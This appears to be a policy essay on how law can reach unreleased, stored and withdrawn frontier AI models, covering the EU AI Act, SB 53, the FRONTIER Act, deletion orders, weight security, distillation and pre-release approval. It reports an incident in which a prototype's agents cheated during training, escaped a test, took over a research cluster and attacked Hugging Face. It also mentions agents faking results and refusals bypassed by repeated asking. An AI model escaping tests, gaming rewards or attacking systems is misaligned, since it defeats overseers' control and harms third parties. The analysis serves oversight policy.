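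OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused a type of training on its latest models, and it now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype, which no customer ever used, and quarantined its weights. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI announced the quarantine itself and could presumably end it.

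### Two slower dangers

Before the breach, the main worry about private models was more gradual harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described two scenarios.

In one scenario, a company uses its best model to build the next one. The model writes code, designs experiments and helps train its successor, which then does the same for the model after it, while people check less and less of the work. If a model has aims that its developers did not intend, it could pass those aims to its successor or weaken the tools meant to detect them. Outsiders would learn of the new models only when the company released one, if it ever did.

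AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Amodei's statements that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's internal code and that Claude has an active role in designing the next Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is much less evidence that a model would deliberately pass on hidden aims to its successor. But the July breach shows that bad behaviour can develop during training without anyone planning it. Cheating and unauthorised messages became more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first forbidden internet access to understand what was happening.

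In the other scenario, the model does what the company wants, and the danger comes from the company. The company keeps its strongest model for itself and gains economic power that nobody outside can see or check. A small group at the top might eventually be able to use that power against democratic institutions.

Concentrating power through an unreleased model would take a large and lasting lead over everyone else, and the documented leads have been short. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it describes the July prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in outside use. A lead of a few months could matter much more if models greatly speed up the development of their successors, so power is most likely to concentrate if research has already accelerated.

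### Is a guarded copy safer?

A model with a few hundred users behind a company's security carries less risk of misuse by its users than one that hundreds of millions of people can reach, because the company knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can dismiss them. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to match the prototype's abilities soon, and attackers will be able to use those to cause harm deliberately.

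The reply is about half right on theft. One guarded server is easier to defend than copies at several cloud companies, but a thief needs only one copy. OpenAI's agents gained full control of a research cluster from the inside, which gives some reason to doubt that the company could keep out a skilled human attacker.

The risk of losing control of a model depends little on how many people use it. In July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face during tests at a single company, with no outside customers involved. The danger depended on how many copies were running, what they could connect to and which safeguards were on. Limiting a model to a few users also raises the risk that power becomes concentrated in their hands.

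Keeping strong models private also hinders defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

### European law covers use better than testing

The EU's AI Act does not state outright whether it covers a model that its developer never releases. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that it mostly does, but considers the question open.

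The case for coverage starts with the Act's rules on AI systems rather than those on models. The Act applies to a company that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding assistant would fit this definition. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to companies elsewhere if people use a system's output in the EU. That last rule might cover a laboratory in California that sends its European staff research produced by an internal model.

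Unreleased models are harder to bring under the Act, because it applies to a general-purpose model only when its developer places it on the market. Pistillo argues that the Act can still cover them, citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles and help courts interpret them. Under this recital, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo points out that most internal models must be built into a system to be useful, because they need tools, permissions and access to the company's computers.

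There are four main arguments on the other side:

- **Purely internal processes.** Recital 97 also exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- **Research before the market.** A model that has never been on the market can still fall under the exclusion for research and development that a withdrawn model has lost.
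- **Scientific research.** Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development.
- **Testing.** Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

Pistillo mentions the exemption for internal processes only in a footnote, but a company's lawyers would cite it first. They might still lose, because work on the next commercial model is arguably essential to a future product, and the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

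The exemption for scientific research covers only models whose "sole" purpose is scientific, so a model that also writes code for products does not qualify. Pistillo compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By that comparison, using a frontier model to develop the next one would look more like product development. Pistillo concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

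Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to applying the Act to unreleased models. Pistillo reads its exemption as covering only the time before any use, so it ends once employees start working with the model. This seems right, and it would bring most long-term internal use under the Act if there is some connection to the EU. But even on this reading, which favours regulators, a prototype still being tested remains exempt. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was such a prototype, unless OpenAI's staff were also using it for ordinary work.

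The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not fit an escape well. The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the breach.

### California requires reports on internal use

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, names internal use explicitly. Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, dates its entry into effect to January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which is almost identical on internal use, follows in January 2027. According to Kwon and Casper, a large frontier developer in California has to:

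- publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- review those assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter;
- state in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use;
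- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns.

None of these duties lets California order a company to stop using a model. They could still help if the reports arrived early enough for someone to act on them. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days.

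The alert of 27 June would not have started New York's or California's reporting deadline, because staff who thought the test could continue would not have thought they had a critical incident to report. California also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July caused neither. If the alert had started both deadlines, a report would have been due in New York on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in, and in California on 12 July, one day after it.

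### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU's rules and with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill. They found three gaps that all four share to some degree.

The first problem is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company cannot tell whether ten engineers using a model for a month is enough, or whether the whole company must be using it. The problem is worse in the federal bill, which would prohibit a developer from deploying a model without complying but defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore break its duty to take part in the government's evaluations and run the model internally for years without triggering the prohibition.

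The second gap is that companies assess internal models at fixed moments, but the models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require an update under criteria the company wrote itself. The quarterly summary is due eventually, but it contains the company's conclusions without the underlying test data.

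The third is that regulators do not know which private models exist. A private model does not lead to the complaints, news stories and independent research that make a released one visible to outsiders. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know whom to ask and for which model. New York requires large frontier developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their private models.

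Officials already know the names of the leading developers, so the lack of a register matters mostly for companies with little or nothing on the market. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, a company valued at $32 billion whose website had about 320 words. Not knowing about particular models is a bigger problem. For example, Hugging Face and the police had evidence of an attack, but until 21 July the public could not connect it to a model that OpenAI had not announced.

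METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. Such investigations would improve knowledge of accidents but do little to reveal a dangerous model that had not yet caused one.

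### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further than any of these laws. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it is one of several bills that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes. Section 8 of this bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains how this would work in the July version:

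1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
2. For a final order, the Secretary needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This order expires after 90 days.
3. The Secretary can renew the final order only by making a new finding, and has to lift it earlier if the company meets its conditions or the risk passes.

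By issuing both orders back to back, the government could stop a model for 135 days based on a single written finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

The obstacle to using the law is the finding of catastrophic risk it requires. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The July agents carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight, but the damage was far below that level.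 A Secretary who knew about them on 11 July could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might break into a hospital next. That argument is reasonable, but it might fail at a hearing where the government has the burden of proof.

Officials would probably at least have heard about the breach. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control even if no one is hurt, and *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. The article objects that the government could see a lot and "still only act on large events". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

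The bill is also weak on retained copies. It counts storing a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the summary of section 8 lists only development, deployment and internal use as things the Secretary may restrict. If spies were about to steal the stored weights, an order to stop using the model would not protect them. The Secretary might address this by making better security a condition for lifting the order. The company also still has the weights after an order expires.

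Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have prevented states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, which put SB 53 at risk. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), neither the revised version nor two newer rival bills would override stronger state laws. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and FRONTIER is the least prescriptive.

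### Applying the AI Kill Switch Act to the breach

Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill would permit an emergency order after a loss of control, but its limits on third-party offers and structured testing make it hard to apply to the case OpenAI disclosed.

| Question | Unreleased prototype | GPT-5.6 Sol |
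|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI offer it to third parties? | No | Yes |
| Was there a loss of control? | Yes, its agents led the attack | Probably, its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset |
| Does the testing exclusion apply? | Arguable | Arguable |
| Could the government issue an order? | Probably not | Yes, if the escape took the agents outside the test |

The government could try to treat the prototype and Sol as one technology, since OpenAI made both and both took part in the same attack. OpenAI would answer that it never offered the prototype to anyone, and it would probably win. The bill would then cover Sol, which played a minor role in the breach, but not the prototype that drove it.

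It is less clear whether the testing exclusion applies. OpenAI could argue that the agents were working on a test throughout, with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that the exclusion exists so that companies can provoke and study bad behaviour. The government could answer that a structured test has limits, that the agents crossed them, and that Hugging Face never agreed to take part. The government's reading is better, because OpenAI's would protect the companies that contain their tests worst by counting everything their models did after escaping as testing.

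Even on that reading, an order would have been most useful between 11 July, when the agents broke in, and 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests on its own. During those days no one had publicly linked the attack to OpenAI, and OpenAI had not made the link either.

### What a rule would have to name

A rule that is meant to reach a model on a private server has to cover the following explicitly:

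- **Storage.** The rule should apply to the weights even when nobody is running them, with security standards for the file and a power to order it sealed or deleted. The FRONTIER Act recognises storage as a source of risk but does not list it among the things an order may restrict.
- **Internal use.** "Extensive" use is too vague. A clearer trigger would be what the model is able to do inside the company, such as changing production code, starting training runs or operating without a person approving each step. The number of copies running at once could be another.
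- **Testing.** Companies need to be able to test dangerous abilities, so some exemption is necessary. It should end when a model reaches a computer outside the test, and companies should have to monitor tests of their strongest models, as OpenAI now does.
- **Affiliates.** A company could otherwise put a model in a separate subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's, but its July text defines an affiliate through control by way of "an intermediary". Read literally, this might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.
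- **Contractors.** Cloud companies, outside testers and data firms may hold a copy or have access to one. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. That exception is useful for safety testing, but the contractor's copy needs the same protection as the developer's, and an emergency order has to bind whoever is running it.

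## Can a model be removed once others hold copies?

How many copies of a model a government can remove depends on how the copies left the developer. A cloud company that hosts the model has a contract with the developer and an address where officials can serve an order, but someone who downloaded or stole the weights may have neither.

### Four routes out

| Route | Withdrawal order to the developer | Recall | Deletion order |
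|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful hosting by cloud partners and customers | Ends the service | Works through the developer's contracts | Reaches every known host |
| Open-weight release | Closes the official download page | Depends on users' goodwill | Reaches only holders whom someone can identify |
| Theft or leak | Does not affect the thief | Does not affect the thief | Works only if the thief is known and within a court's power |
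| Distillation | Stops further copying of abilities | Does not affect the new model | Would have to target the rival's own model |

Lawful hosts are the easiest to deal with because the developer knows who they are and can end their licence, even if they are abroad. A US court order also binds anyone who knowingly helps the named company break it, which would normally include a host that kept the model running.

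An open-weight release is the hardest to reverse. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. The safeguards built into the model are also weak. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A legislature could make it a crime to possess a particular model, but the police would still have to find the people who had it.

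A leak starts as a theft or a breach of contract but soon resembles an open-weight release, because strangers all over the world have the weights. A spy agency that steals the weights and keeps them to itself adds only one holder, but that holder will ignore any court order.

Withdrawing a model helps against distillation, because a rival trains its own model on the original's answers and can't get new ones after the service closes. But the rival keeps the answers it has already collected and any model it has trained on them.

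### Three models that were taken down

When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub against a script that downloaded the files. But converted copies stayed on Hugging Face for years. Meta had little reason to keep pursuing them, because in July 2023 it released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, created GPT-4chan as a provocation. He further trained the open model GPT-J on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan. He used the model to post there more than 30,000 times and put its weights on Hugging Face (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue,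 at first suggested keeping the model online but adding more warnings and removing the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff eventually blocked all access.

By the time GPT-4chan was withdrawn, other people had copies. The instructions for a popular program for running models at home listed the Internet Archive and file sharing as sources for it. Even if every copy had vanished, anyone with modest skills could have rebuilt the model from GPT-J and the 4chan dataset, which were both public.

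Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was public for longer before its removal. The company Runway published it in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, and urged sites to stop distributing versions without safety measures where feasible. Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without a public explanation. Users put up a mirror on the same site under almost the same name, so software that relied on the old address needed little more than an updated address to keep working.

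Copies of all three models remained available after their removal. But these cases are imperfect evidence about a dangerous frontier model, because no government was hunting for the copies and nobody thought that mass deaths were at stake. A determined campaign would have removed copies from more public download sites. All three models also had versions small enough to run on ordinary computers. The largest open-weight models of 2026 need machines that few individuals own, so an order to commercial hosts would cut off most casual users, but it would do little to stop a company or state with its own servers.

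### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first did so in 2019, according to Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested personal data from Facebook users and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. The FTC told it to delete the data and also any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. Similar orders followed:

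- Everalbum, a photo storage company, had to delete face recognition models that it had trained on its users' photos (2021).
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built on children's data from its weight-loss app (2022).
- Ring, a maker of home cameras, had to delete models that it had developed from customers' recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible (2023).
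- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had to delete the photos behind a face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals, along with any models derived from them (2024).

The FTC relied mostly on the companies' word. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and then had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete what they had received. The FTC could demand records and interview staff later, but the Everalbum order did not require an inspector to watch the deletion or look for other copies. A false statement would have exposed executives to prosecution, a strong deterrent for a company that intends to stay in business.

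These orders punished the wrongful use of data. If a developer had lawfully trained a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the FTC would have no obvious ground for ordering the developer to delete it. A government would need a separate power to order deletion for safety reasons.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, sees advantages in deleting models, because a company that deletes only the data can keep profiting from the model and use it to help train the next one. But he objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under the FTC's wording, a company would have to destroy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars even if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of its training material and contributed nothing to its value. The rule applies whether or not the company knew about the data. It also gives private plaintiffs a powerful threat. *The New York Times*,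 for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles.

He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much of a burden deletion would place on everyone affected, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the FTC's use of deletion.

Much of this objection no longer applies when the model itself is dangerous, because the order would then be based on what the model can do rather than on a few bad files in its training data. The point about milder remedies, such as locking the weights away, still holds.

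### Proving that no copy remains

An inspector can identify a file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and watch staff wipe the disk that holds it. Confirming that no copy remains would require ruling out a copy on every disk where someone might have put one.

Copying leaves no mark on the weights, and a one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive. Searching for files with the same hash finds only exact copies, because compressing the weights or changing a single number changes the hash. Developers also routinely make many copies, such as backups, versions saved during training and compressed versions that are cheaper to run, so even an honest company could easily miss one when deleting a model.

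The number of holders makes this much worse. Suppose that each holder, independently of the others, has a 99% chance of deleting its copy:

- With 5 cloud hosts, the chance that every copy is gone is 0.99^5, or about 95%.
- With 1,000 people who downloaded the model, it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Real holders would be less obliging than this, and anyone with a surviving copy can make more.

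A developer can more easily prove that no usable copy of a model remains if it prepares in advance. It could store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, including any the developer didn't know about. Complete records of the data leaving its servers would help show that no unencrypted copy got out. However, a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that machine may be able to take them. Encryption also can't help withdraw an open-weight model, because others already have the unencrypted weights.

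### How well the weights are guarded

OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet reliably keep their weights from the most capable governments. Security assessments put both companies at or slightly below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target, as a talk called *Security* explains. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the RAND report behind the scale identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights.

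Reuters could not verify the ratings, which come from two unnamed people, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. They are still plausible, because Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the advanced techniques of state-backed hackers (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

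Better security would slow the companies down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures are burdensome for a model that engineers work on every day and customers use around the clock. They are much less burdensome for a withdrawn model, if the company has really stopped using it, because the file can be kept offline in a vault. A withdrawal order could require such storage with little added burden on the company.

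Even if every copy of a model were gone, someone with enough computing power and the methods used to make it could build a similar one. RAND points out that companies can keep a model's weights on a few secure servers, but the methods are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

### Copying abilities without the file

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. It says they targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

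As the agencies describe it, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They sent requests through intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. By mid-2026, Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

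China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's defence of distillation as normal practice makes it hard to believe that little of it took place, but doesn't settle whether it was wrongful.

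It is also unclear how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from distillation and how much from its developers' skill. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains part of K3 but nothing close to all of it.

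Moonshot then publishes its weights, which is what matters most for withdrawal. Abilities can pass from a closed model, which its developer could withdraw, into an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover such a model if a court found the copying unlawful. But if distillation had contributed only a little, the disproportion that Wilf-Townsend warns about would be severe. An American court also could not make a company in Beijing obey, let alone everyone who had downloaded the weights.

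Preventing copying is more promising than deleting copies. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer attention to accounts that run day and night. They also suggest that providers give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

### How many months a withdrawal buys

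Even without theft or distillation, other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

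Other estimates vary with the date and the skill tested:

- For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026.
- AISI found 4 to 7 months for hacking skills in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026.
- The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which suspects the centre of having a political agenda.

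How far open-weight models appear to lag depends on the test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer can tune a model for a test it has seen, so the public tests may understate the lag. A fair estimate for late 2026 is about three months on general tests and about six for hacking.

This lag limits what a government gains by withdrawing a closed model. If open-weight models trail closed ones by L days, withdrawing a closed model t days after release keeps that level of ability from the public for roughly L − t days, or less if a rival sells an equally good closed model. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, became downloadable 148 days later, on 4 November. If the suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June had been permanent, it would have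 kept that level of ability from the public for at most 145 days by this measure.

Withdrawing a model could extend that period by lengthening rivals' lag, since they must query a model to distil it, though nobody knows by how much. The period could also be longer for a particular dangerous ability, which may spread more slowly than general ability does. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

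A delay of a few months can help a lot if defenders use the time. Software companies can repair weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools, but they have to be quick. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The same delay would help much less against a model that helps people make pathogens, because nobody can update human bodies the way a company updates a browser.

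The lag also limits how long theft of a retained copy is a serious concern, because a thief gains little by stealing a withdrawn model once anyone can download an equally capable one. Theft remains a concern while the withdrawn model is far ahead of anything public, and public alternatives do not reduce the risk of loss of control inside the company.

### The case for openness

AISI warns that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but it also explains well why people want open weights. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

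Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July attack, and Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety group SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both have a point, since well-staffed companies like Hugging Face can turn a new model into a defence within days, but most of the organisations that criminals attack can't adapt that quickly.

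Any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes prices down. In July 2026 an average task in one set of tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model and $2.75 with Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The article adds that the US government's unpredictable decisions about access to models such as Fable were also driving customers to Chinese open-weight models. A government that withdraws closed models too readily may therefore push users towards open-weight models, which it can't withdraw.

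These are good reasons to publish the weights of many models, but they don't make publication reversible. One benefit AISI lists is that the provider can't change or retire an open-weight model once people rely on it, and this also prevents a recall. Anyone deciding whether to publish therefore has to weigh the benefits against every danger that users might discover after release. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open-weight models, so it covers only those that a company could still withdraw after a mistake.

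## What would a rule requiring approval before release have to cover?

Testing before release becomes an approval process when the developer must wait for a decision and the authority can refuse. One executive order and three bills in the United States show how much the details of such a rule matter. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the oldest of the three bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. Congress has not passed any of the bills.

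| Measure | Must developers take part? | Who tests | Time for the review | Release without a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | Allowed |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | National Security Agency (NSA) | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Allowed if the government misses its deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organisations | No limit reported | Forbidden |
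| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, above 10^26 training operations | Department of Energy | No limit reported | Allowed if the developer takes part in the programme |

### From a test to a permission

The executive order sets out a sequence of voluntary steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking ability.
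2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The government had considered a 90-day period, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The order gives the government no power to refuse, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. The test measures only hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

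The American AI Security Act would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. That works well if the recommendation is to add a filter, but if nobody knows how to make the model safe, the NSA would have to be able to recommend against releasing it at all. The Commerce Department's detailed regulations would need to state that it can.

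Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and independent organisations to do the testing. Gottheimer objects that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about weapons, because much of what testers need to know about them is secret. For most other risks, clearances matter less than skill and independence from the company.

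Schiff argued in October that rules should be mandatory because companies and countries face a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He argued that voluntary promises are hard to keep because a company that takes more care than its rivals falls behind them.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid deployment unless the developer was taking part in its testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This isn't quite an approval rule, because a developer could hand over everything the testers asked for, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The programme would be a seven-year trial. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the results to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences.

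Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update expects this to hurt even the largest companies, but that seems doubtful. At the minimum rate, a company that broke the rule for 30 days would owe $30 million, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop. A company competing closely with others might decide to break the rule and pay the penalty.

### When the authority is late

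If developers may release a model when the government misses its deadline, as in the American AI Security Act, safety depends on how many testers the government employs. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a similar proposal, in which CAISI, the government's testing centre, could not block a release and developers could release their models if it ran out of time. The institute concluded that such a requirement binds developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

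If six developers each submitted four new or substantially changed models a year, and each review occupied one team for 45 days, the agency would have 24 reviews taking 1,080 team-days. It would need three teams working all year without a break. It would need more teams if rivals submitted their models in the same month, which is likely because they watch each other's releases closely.

The opposite default, blocking release when officials haven't answered, will tend to make reviews longer, because an official may lose their job for approving a dangerous model but faces little blame for delaying a good one.

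A rule requiring approval before release has to say whether a developer may go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this differently at different stages. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however late the decision. An AI rule could similarly let a developer give its model to a small group of vetted partners after a missed deadline, but not to the public. The clock should also stop while the agency waits for information from the developer, or a company could get its model to those partners by answering slowly.

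Requiring approval also changes who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the government would have to justify stopping a model. Under an approval rule, the model stays off the market until someone shows that it is safe enough, so the developer loses if the evidence is unclear. The standard for approval therefore matters more than almost anything else in the law. A standard of "no serious risk" would block nearly every frontier model, and a standard of "no proven catastrophe" would block none. A developer whose model is refused also needs written reasons, a chance to fix the fault and resubmit the model, and access to a court.

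### Whether the government already licenses models

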